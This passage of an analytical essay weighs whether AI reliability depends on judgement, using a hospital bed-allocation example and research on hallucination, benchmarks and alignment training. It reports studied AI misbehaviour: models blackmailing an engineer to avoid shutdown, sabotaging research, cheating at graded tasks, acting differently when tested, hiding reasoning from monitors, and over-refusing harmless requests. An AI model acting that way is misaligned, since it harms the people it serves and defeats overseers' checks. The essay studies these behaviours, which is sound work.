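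Hamilton compares agents with large, long-lived mammals. These mammals have vastly more cells than a mouse, and any of those cells could turn cancerous, yet they don't get correspondingly more cancer. This is probably because they evolved better ways of correcting errors, although biologists still debate the reason. People may have a similar advantage over AI agents. In METR's first data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20 per cent of the time on tasks of 12 hours. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, they would have succeeded on only 0.4 per cent of the 12-hour tasks. Ord suggests that people may be better at repairing subtasks that went wrong, but he also notes that the data combine people of different ability. That would make success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer, as combining easy and hard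 tasks would.

Voting is another way to remove errors. If three voters are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they always make the same mistake together, the majority is still wrong 10 per cent of the time. When errors are independent, voting can make long tasks much more reliable. Three voters with an error rate of 1 per cent, voting on each of 100 steps, would get every step right 97 per cent of the time.

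Repeated runs of one model tend to succeed or fail on the same tasks, which limits how many errors a majority vote among them can correct. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon, the model solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao, citing work by Nguyen and Fithian, reports that all the runs in a set had the same outcome in 83 per cent of sets across METR's data, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if errors were independent.

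Suppose GPT-5 succeeds on 70 per cent of its attempts at the mixed third of tasks, and the result of three runs could be chosen by majority vote. Voting would raise its success rate on that third to 78 per cent, but its overall success rate only from 57 to 59 per cent, because voting does not help with the tasks it always fails. A hospital would do better with three different voters, such as a doctor and two models from different companies, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

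### Whether judgement fails through many small errors

The bed agent may read forty facts, but it decides only once what to work out from them. Suppose it works out which patient is most likely to survive with the bed. The 34-year-old's chance would be 90 per cent and the 71-year-old's 45, so it recommends the 34-year-old. It has read and compared every number correctly, but it has ignored how each patient would do without the bed, so it has missed that the bed would raise the 71-year-old's chance by more. A doctor might still choose the 34-year-old, but would at least have considered how much the bed would help each patient.

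Framing the question badly is a single error at the start that affects everything after it, and reducing misreadings that are already rare hardly helps. If the agent reads each of the forty facts correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and frames the question well 80 per cent of the time, it gets everything right 77 per cent of the time. Reducing its misreadings tenfold raises that to 80 per cent, whereas framing the question well 90 per cent of the time raises it to 86. The accumulation claim is much more plausible for agents that still misread one fact in a hundred. Such an agent is more likely to misread at least one of forty facts than to frame the question badly, if it does the latter 20 per cent of the time.

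METR's newest results suggest that models face obstacles besides length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updates METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

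Designing an evaluation takes many steps, so accumulated small errors could explain why the designs failed. They are a poor explanation for the result on scoring arguments, because scoring one argument presumably takes few steps. The models could have misread some of the arguments, but a model that completes software tasks lasting many hours is unlikely to misread a page of text because of accumulated errors.

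Some judgements do require a long series of choices. Over a year, a researcher makes dozens of choices about what to measure, which results to believe and when to abandon an idea, and an agent doing the same work could get any of them wrong. But few of these choices have to be exactly right. Several research plans may lead to the same finding, and a researcher who picks a slow one can switch later. The p^n formula counts any wrong step as failure of the whole task, so it is too pessimistic for work with many routes to success. It is about right for a choice that nobody can undo, such as giving the bed to one patient when the other two can't wait.

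### Random and systematic failures

Repeated runs could expose a bad decision only if the agent doesn't make the same error every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into bias² + variance, as Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein do for human judgement. On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to pick different answers on different runs. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It compares failures dominated by bias to consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents.

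Suppose two models each answer a four-option question correctly 40 per cent of the time. One spreads its mistakes evenly, choosing each wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, so its most common answer over many runs is the right one. The other chooses the same wrong answer the remaining 60 per cent of the time, so its most common answer is wrong. Voting over many runs therefore improves only the first model's accuracy.

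TechRadar's *Testing AI is not like testing software*, an opinion piece by the founder of a testing company, summarises the paper's main result as errors shifting towards variance when models face harder problems and reason for longer. It adds that more capable models become more incoherent on hard tasks. In an artificial setting the researchers built to check their findings, variance came to make up most of the error as models grew. If the same is true of hard decisions, repeated runs of the bed agent should give different answers fairly often, and the hospital could use those differences as a warning.

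Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model improves. If squared bias falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.06, error-incoherence rises from 33 to 55 per cent, although total error falls by nearly two-thirds. TechRadar's conclusion that AI gets worse as it thinks for longer therefore doesn't follow from a rising share of variance.

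METR's finding that most sets of runs end the same way suggests systematic failure, but it isn't necessarily a contradiction, because METR records only whether each run passed. An agent that fails a programming task six times with six different bugs is highly variable in what it does, yet it has the same record as an agent that fails six times because it misunderstood the request in the same way. Telling the two apart requires reading the attempts.

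The multiple-choice measure also needs a known right answer, which the bed decision doesn't have. Without one, the hospital can observe variance directly but not bias. If its agent's choice varies among the three patients over ten runs, the staff can see that the decision is unsettled and call a doctor. But if the agent chooses the 34-year-old all ten times, judging that patient the most likely to survive, nothing in the results will prompt the staff to ask how the patients would do without the bed.

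## Whether better judgement is what makes systems reliable

An agent with better judgement might ask that question itself. If it reviewed its reasoning, it could notice that it had compared the patients' chances if given the bed but not their chances without it, and start again. According to the reverse claim, systems make many basic errors like this one because they don't supervise their own thinking, so better judgement has to come before reliability.

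Johnson and colleagues give the most developed argument for this view and apply it to unreliability, bias and inflexibility. An agent that allocates hospital beds would be unreliable in their sense if it ranked patients by need on Monday and by expected benefit on Tuesday. If it monitored its own strategies, it should detect the switch.

Bias means being wrong in a predictable direction. Johnson and colleagues think it usually comes from biased inputs, such as records from hospitals that rarely gave beds to people over 70. A wise system would notice the gap in its data, ask for more data and correct for the cause. Inflexibility means doing worse on unfamiliar inputs. A wise system would lower its confidence on those inputs and manage the uncertainty. The remedy for bias would be the most valuable, since averaging many runs doesn't remove a consistent error. It may also be the hardest to build,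 because a model usually can't search its training data and would have to infer what is missing.

The argument needs several premises, and evidence could refute each of them.

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Most basic errors come from choosing a poor strategy or not checking its result | Most errors remain when someone gives the system a good strategy and makes it check |
| The system has some sign that it is going wrong | Its confidence is no higher when it is right than when it is wrong |
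| It can act on that sign by trying again, asking or declining | It notices errors but rarely fixes them, or spoils as many right answers as it repairs |
| Nothing else would remove these errors | Better scanners, data or practice remove them while judgement stays the same |

Only the strict version of the claim needs the last premise, which is false because a barcode reader is reliable without exercising judgement. The softer version, that better judgement would remove many basic errors, is a more serious proposal.

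### Knowing when not to answer

Hallucination is the clearest case for the softer version, because a system can avoid a false answer just by answering "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces false answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but nothing else in the text helps it work out a birthday it has seen only once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will give false answers about at least 20 per cent of birthdays at the end of this stage, even if every document is true. Better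 judgement can't supply the missing dates, but it could stop the model from inventing them.

Later training should teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while declining earns none, so always guessing gives the highest expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting doubt. The tenth gives partial credit, but its marking guide may still rank "I don't know" below an answer that contains hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones, so models also learn to sound sure.

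Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should include a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. An answer that has probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 at 0.9. Most benchmarks now have no penalty, which is equivalent to a threshold of zero.

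Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 90 per cent chance of answering each of the first 50 correctly, but only a 30 per cent chance on each of the rest. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores nothing, the model scores 60 on average when it answers everything and 45 when it declines the harder half, so guessing raises its leaderboard score. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, it scores −60 on average when it answers everything (60 − 3 × 40) and 30 when it declines the harder half (45 − 3 × 5). Declining the harder half reduces the average number of wrong answers from 40 to 5, but also reduces the number of right answers from 60 to 45.

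The model can gain these points only if its confidence is lower on the questions that are harder for it. If its confidence is 60 per cent on every question, its best policy at a threshold of 0.75 is to decline all 100, which makes it useless. Some current agents are close to this position, such as the one whose confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones on GAIA.

This explanation of hallucination only partly supports the reverse claim. It implies that many false answers would disappear if models acted on their own uncertainty, as Johnson and colleagues would expect. But guessing may be the best policy under the way a model is scored, as it is for a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research that found signals in models' internal activity of whether an answer was true. A model that guesses may therefore already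 have the signals of uncertainty it needs, and training may have taught it to ignore them. If so, developers could fix the problem by changing how answers are scored, without first building a new ability.

Two experiments suggest that this explanation is at least partly right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models to decline when their confidence fell below a stated threshold, and tested them on difficult mathematics. As the threshold rose, their false answers fell quickly, while leading commercial models and a model with standard training adapted more slowly. At a threshold of 1, the trained models gave no false answers, although a model that declined every question would also give none. The experiment shows that models can learn to respond to this kind of incentive, but not that the scoring has reduced errors in the products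 people use, since most of the benchmarks that developers compete on had not adopted it.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tried a simpler approach, instructing three older OpenAI models to abstain when they lacked evidence. On a test of 50 questions, the instruction stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from giving any false answers, but both also declined 10 per cent of the questions they could have answered. GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave false answers 6 per cent of the time, and a second safeguard reduced that to 4 per cent, a difference of one question. The test is very small, but if one sentence of instruction can stop a model from guessing, the model could already abstain.

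How often a system should decline to answer depends on how much harm its errors do. Kalai and colleagues admit that their scheme treats all errors alike, because the makers of a general benchmark can't know how much harm a mistake would do in every setting. A hospital can estimate that harm for its own tasks. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, the agent should answer only when its confidence is above c/(1 + c). For example, c might be 1 for a room number, which gives a threshold of 50 per cent, and 99 for a blood group, which gives a threshold of 99 per cent.

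Declining also requires somebody to take over. A nurse can read a smudged page for the agent, but if no doctor is available at night, declining to recommend a patient for the bed is probably a bad decision.

### Teaching reasons instead of cases

The reverse claim is true only if a system that learns good judgement in some situations will also behave well in others. Johnson and colleagues doubt that ordinary training achieves this, because it rewards the output rather than the reasoning, and an output can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. They suggest training a model to recognise, for example, when a situation calls for humility, and to reason accordingly.

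Anthropic tested a similar idea on its Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it works as an agent with a strong goal and can achieve it unethically. In one, the agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved across the three tests. They measured the amount of training in tokens (words or pieces of words).

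| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

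Every example in the first set showed the AI resisting a temptation almost identical to the one in the test, yet training on them removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. Adding reasons removed most of the misbehaviour. Training on examples of advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though giving advice in a chat looks very different from acting alone with access to a company's email.

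The researchers also ran a separate automated audit, which looks for many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall. Training on cases similar to the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from the tests.

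These results are good evidence that a model which learns why an action is right will apply the lesson more widely than one which only copies the action. They are much weaker evidence that judgement removes basic errors. Blackmail is a failure of ethics, and Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure whether the advice made Claude better at reading a chart or counting objects. The result also depended on the high quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, training on the advice did little, and the model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

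A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes this as a general problem for such evaluations, but recognising a test does not always improve the results. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about what an evaluator wanted respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful assessment seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results. Writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

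The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found one kind of training that generalised and another that didn't, and even their successes had odd gaps. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on documents about the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, as if they had learned about a character without fully adopting it. Lindsey's assessment is the better guide to what a developer should expect from an untested method, but the experiments show that some methods do much better.

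The spread of bad habits has been just as hard to predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure computer code and found that it became immoral in general. Its suggestions for making money all involved theft and violence. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. It went on to cheat at other graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers made the request look like a graded task. Developers can't yet predict whether a bad habit will spread generally, as in the first experiment, or stay within one category of task, as in the second. A hospital therefore can't assume that an agent that advises doctors wisely will also assign beds wisely by itself.

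### Rules and judgement in the companies' documents

Leading AI companies have nevertheless bet heavily on judgement. Anthropic's constitution guides Claude largely through principles and the reasons for them, and, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* points out, this can work only if the model understands notions such as "helpful" and "harmless". OpenAI moved in the same direction in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values that include honesty and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI kept some firm limits and human oversight, but dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

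The main argument for this approach is that nobody can write a rule for everything. Johnson and colleagues expect any attempt to list every rule of wise behaviour to fail for the same reasons as expert systems, which were earlier AI programs that worked from hand-written rules. Kutasov and colleagues similarly argue that developers can't include in training every situation in which Claude might do harm.

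The great advantages of fixed rules are that people can predict what they require and check whether a system obeyed them. If a hospital forbids its agent to consider insurance, an auditor can change the insurer in 1,000 old cases and count how many recommendations change. If the hospital instead tells the agent to treat patients fairly, two careful auditors may disagree about whether the same recommendation was fair. Some of OpenAI's tests check for breaches of the Model Spec's principles by comparing a model's responses with defined criteria. To write such criteria, somebody has to turn part of each principle into something like a rule.

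Auditors can also check a system's judgement by reading the reasoning it writes down, but this is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity instead. Until such methods are dependable, the case for rules is stronger than it was a year ago, because rules are easier to audit.

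However, a rule makes a system predictable only if the system follows it, and models sometimes break even simple written instructions. The hospital would do better to remove insurance details from the records before the agent sees them. Software can enforce that kind of rule every time, but not a rule like "keep promises unless breaking one would save a life".

The choice also depends on how common unusual cases are. Suppose 95 of every 100 decisions are ordinary, and a rule gets all of these right and the other five wrong. An agent that relies on judgement gets 97 per cent of the ordinary decisions and 60 per cent of the unusual ones right, or about 95 out of 100, the same as the rule. If it followed the rule in ordinary cases and used judgement only in unusual ones, it would get 98 right. To do that, it would have to recognise which cases are unusual, an ability that Johnson and colleagues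 count as metacognition.

Even with equal scores, the rule has an advantage, because its errors fall on particular kinds of cases that the hospital can learn to send to a doctor. Kutasov and colleagues also think narrow fixes are sometimes sensible, such as training a model directly against a specific trick that gets past its safeguards. They wanted broader training to address blackmail because they saw it as a symptom of a much wider failure.

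### Errors that judgement doesn't prevent

Many basic errors have little to do with strategy. Johnson and colleagues themselves treat low-level vision as a problem that people solve almost by pure calculation, without wisdom. Visual errors made up nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers on Google's elementary questions, and longer reasoning helped least with them. The premise that most basic errors come from poor strategies therefore looks false, at least on that test.

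Judgement can still limit the harm from poor vision if the system can sometimes tell when it has misread something. Suppose an agent misreads 10 of every 1,000 values, and flags six of those along with 20 values it read correctly. A nurse who checks the 26 flagged values will remove 60 per cent of the errors without checking the other 974. The agent still misreads just as many values, and the four errors it did not flag remain.

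Counting errors are harder to classify. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues regard the mistake as a sign of a poor model for the task. Language models receive words in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters.

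Someone who holds the reverse claim could reply that spelling out the word is a better strategy, and that choosing it takes metacognition. But R1 may just have learned a habit of spelling words out. A calculator also uses a dependable method every time, without judging whether the problem calls for it. We can't tell from the correct count which explanation is right.

Another difficulty is that a system that monitors itself may have the same blind spots when checking decisions as when making them. Kutasov and colleagues ran into this when they selected training examples. They first used a language model instructed to reject any example in which the AI misbehaved, which produced the 15 per cent result. A preference model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, produced even worse results. They think this was because the preference model, which was similar to Claude, was poor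 at recognising good behaviour in those dilemmas.

Yet the step that most improved the advice also had Claude correcting Claude. It may have worked because Claude had the relevant part of the constitution in front of it when it rewrote each answer, so it could compare the answer with a standard it hadn't just made up. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately, but it suggests how a hospital might use a second copy of its bed agent. If the hospital only asks the copy whether the recommendation is right, the copy may well approve it. If the hospital tells it to list each patient's chance of survival with and without the bed, the missing comparison should become obvious. But someone at the hospital has to know that this comparison matters, which also takes judgement.

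Johnson and colleagues suggest using separately trained models to challenge a result before anyone acts on it, but models trained on much the same text may share many faults. They also suggest that a system pause and reconsider whenever its confidence falls below a set level, but this wouldn't help when the system is confidently wrong.

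## How to test a claim about the order of abilities

A hospital that tries out several AI agents may find that the ones that read charts well also choose patients well. The dependence claim would explain this pattern, because good choices would require sound reading, but so would the reverse claim, because good judgement would prevent misreadings. A third explanation is that some companies build models that are better at everything. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can look for a system that has one ability without the other, compare models that are equally capable overall, improve one ability and see whether the other follows, or check which ability improved first.

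### Finding a counterexample

A single system with good judgement and poor basic abilities would refute the strict form of the dependence claim. For the test to be fair, the system must show both with the same settings, and its failures must recur over repeated attempts. The failures must also be in abilities that defenders of the claim named as basic beforehand. Otherwise, the defenders can reply that they never meant to include an ability such as counting loops.

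If nobody finds a counterexample, the claim gains only a little support. A handful of companies train most leading models by similar methods, so a combination of abilities may be missing because nobody has tried to produce it.

A test can also produce a false counterexample. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the goal as well as the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, yet it scored only 7.8 per cent on games that untrained people can solve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the testing software. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn.

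When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. A low score can also mean that a model finished levels slowly rather than failed them. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the scoring rule squares a model's efficiency, so a model that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline to finish a level gets 25 per cent for it.

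The later GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark depended heavily on the software it ran in. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with the standard software, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserves its hidden reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, which came from the standard software. With that software, the rise was from 7.8 to 62.7. A hospital should test an agent in the software it will use, and a researcher who claims a counterexample should check that the failure occurs in more than one set-up.

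### Comparing equally capable models

Suppose researchers give many models a test of reliability, a test of judgement and a broad set of capability tests. Reliability and judgement correlate at 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect relation and 0 none at all. That looks like a strong link, but each of them also correlates at 0.9 with general capability. The partial correlation estimates how closely reliability and judgement go together among models of equal capability. If a is the correlation between reliability and judgement, b the correlation between reliability and capability, and c the correlation between judgement and capability, the formula is:

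(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Two abilities that each correlate at 0.9 with capability would correlate with each other at 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) even if nothing else connected them. If their observed correlation is 0.8, controlling for capability reduces it to (0.8 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05, so the apparent link disappears.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more intuitive way to do the same calculation. Researchers predict each model's reliability from its capability and note how far the actual score is above or below the prediction. They do the same for judgement, then correlate the two sets of differences. A positive correlation means that models that are more reliable than their capability predicts also tend to have better judgement than it predicts.

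The correlation between two measures can weaken sharply after adjusting for overall differences between models and languages. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of 0.84 between general knowledge and its measure of cultural sensitivity. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average lowered this to 0.23. The same adjustment weakened the correlation between knowledge and the success rate of attacks on the models from −0.47 to −0.03.

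The result depends heavily on how well the researchers measure capability. Suppose their capability tests are somewhat noisy, so that reliability and judgement each correlate with the measured score at 0.8 instead of 0.9. The partial correlation is then 0.16/0.36, or 0.44, so a link that comes entirely from capability seems to remain after controlling for it.

Comparing only equally capable models can also hide a real dependence. If accurate reading contributes to a model's general capability, and general capability improves its judgement, then judgement benefits from reading in a way this comparison would not show. A partial correlation near zero therefore weakens the argument from the original pattern, but it doesn't refute the claim that judgement depends on accurate reading.

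Correlation is a poor test of whether one ability requires another. If judgement requires sound reading, every model that judges well should also read well. But many models could read well and still judge badly, which would make the correlation weak even though the claim was true. Researchers should also plot the two scores against each other and check whether any model combines good judgement with poor reading.

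### Which safety tests mostly measured capability

This approach became prominent through a dispute about AI safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as gains in safety, because many safety benchmarks measured much the same thing as capability benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then correlated the capability scores with the models' results on each safety benchmark, which they scored so that higher always meant safer.

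| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as approving an organ transplant | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Commits few ethical violations in text-based adventure games | −0.53 |
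| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. For example, we would expect ETHICS and TruthfulQA to correlate at about 0.67 (0.82 × 0.81) through capability alone. Concluding from that correlation that moral knowledge depends on truthfulness would repeat the mistake in the worked example.

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, while MACHIAVELLI records what it does. If the same contrast holds for the bed decision, a test of whether an agent knows that promises matter will mostly measure capability, but a test of whether it gives the promise any weight may not. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring it, because they found that plausible arguments were poor predictors of which benchmarks would track capability.

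They also found that the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, largely measures accuracy. Across chat models, it correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20. Even two perfectly calibrated models can have different Brier scores. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence has a Brier score, or average squared error, of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4), while one that does the same at 90 per cent scores 0.09. The entire predictability part of Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score is a Brier score, so the overall score could correlate with judgement simply because both correlate with accuracy. A study of the order of abilities should instead use the separate measures of consistency and calibration.

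*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests with the same label often agreed with each other no more than with other tests. Tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as with each other, and safety tests with the same label often disagreed. One popular test of bias tracked reasoning more closely than it tracked other tests of bias. Its questions include which of two people is strong when the text doesn't say, and a model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

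Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's scoring method predicted its results better than the ability it was supposed to measure. Results were especially similar among tests graded by a language model. If researchers use one language model to grade both reading and judgement, the shared grader may make the two abilities seem linked. Desai and colleagues did not control for general capability in their comparisons, and they recommend doing so in future work.

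Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, show why a single score may be the wrong thing to compare. They analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. One factor explained only 47 per cent of the differences between models, while three (strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context) explained 77 per cent. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A bed agent that calls a doctor about every case would likewise seem humble but be useless. Judgement may also consist of several abilities, only some of which depend on basic skills.

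### Small samples, easy tests and wrong answers

There are few leading models to compare, so strong correlations can arise by chance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, first found what looked like a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

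Wang and colleagues calculate that a study of about 20 models can dependably detect only partial correlations of around 0.62 or more. By the same standard, detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 models. Even that estimate is optimistic, because models from the same company resemble each other and so provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

Easy tests hide correlations because the best models all get the same score. Wang and colleagues tested whether models would help with harmful requests disguised by a role-play prompt, and 11 of 22 models refused every time. When they averaged the results over three kinds of disguise, no model had a perfect score. The correlation with a separate test of harmful behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.72, controlling for general knowledge.

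GPT-6 Astra's scores on the puzzle games show the same problem. With the standard software, they ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the other software, they were between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting, so effort could hardly affect them.

Wrong answer keys can make a good system look bad at basic tasks. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 24 of the 50 airline tasks had faults such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, and that their calibration improved the most.

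Suppose an agent solves all 50 tasks with complete confidence, but the answer key is wrong on ten. The agent will appear 80 per cent accurate and badly overconfident. It will still look perfectly consistent, because the same ten answers are marked wrong on every run. This may be why consistency did not reliably improve on the sound tasks. If the agent also had excellent judgement, a researcher who trusted the key might present it as a counterexample to the claim that good judgement depends on reliability.

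A scoring rule can also give high marks to a system that exercises no judgement. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested scored. Researchers can catch this problem by including a few programs that always give the same answer in every comparison. For the bed decision, one program could always pick the youngest patient and another could always call a doctor.

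### Improving one ability alone

An experiment on a single model avoids many of these problems. OpenAI changed two settings and GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled. A difference in general capability could not explain the gain, because the model was the same. A researcher can test judgement in a similar way by giving an agent verified records in place of scans.

Verified records show only whether the agent needs to read well when it makes a decision. The dependence claim is about whether it had to read well to learn judgement, and researchers can test that only by training the abilities separately.

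Training rarely changes only one ability. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on advice about ethical dilemmas also changed how it acted as an agent. Researchers therefore need to compare the trained model with a copy that gets the same amount of training on something unrelated. They also need to test more than one model, because abilities can be related differently in different models. Boglioni and colleagues trained models to tell whether one sentence follows from another, and tracked their scores on seven other collections of such questions. After they removed the effect of progress on the trained collection, scores on two of the others could rise together in one model and move in opposite directions in another.

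If training a system in reading also improves its judgement, then reading helps judgement, but judgement might still be possible without it. To test whether reading is necessary, researchers have to try to improve judgement while reading stays poor.

### Why timing proves little

Children usually learn to walk before they learn to read, but a child who can't walk can still learn to read. If AI systems became reliable before they showed good judgement, judgement might depend on reliability, or developers might just have worked on reliability first. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and rule-following improved more than consistency because developers deliberately trained for them, but outsiders can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods secret.

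The date when an ability arrives also depends on the test. If scoring 30 per cent on the public puzzle games counts as being able to play them, then in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol could play them with OpenAI's settings but not with the official software. Timing is informative mainly when the supposedly later ability clearly comes first. A system that has good judgement before it has sound basics is a counterexample to the claim that the basics must come first, even if its basics improve later.

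### A study of the bed decision

To test the dependence claim on the hospital's agent, researchers would first ask the claim's defenders which basic abilities they consider necessary and how many errors they would allow. Suppose the defenders name chart reading and allow one misread value in 100. The researchers would then take a model that misreads five in 100 and give four copies of it extra training: one in reading charts, one in weighing patients' claims from typed records, one in both, and one in unrelated tasks.

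In the reading test, each copy reads 1,000 values from scanned charts five times, and software compares its answers with values that nurses have verified. In the judgement test, each copy makes a recommendation for each of 400 new cases, using verified, typed records so that misreading a chart can't affect the result. Three doctors rate these recommendations, mixed with some from experienced colleagues, without knowing who wrote each one. A recommendation counts as good if at least two of the doctors find it defensible.

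Some cases also appear in a second version with one change. A different insurer should not affect the recommendation, but news that the chosen patient can no longer benefit from the bed should change it. A copy gets no credit for the case if it responds wrongly to the change. The researchers first try the cases on other models and replace any that every model gets right. They run all four copies in the same software.

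The table shows invented results for two possibilities. In both, the experienced doctors' own decisions count as good 78 per cent of the time.

| Extra training | Values misread | Good decisions if judgement doesn't depend on reading | Good decisions if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
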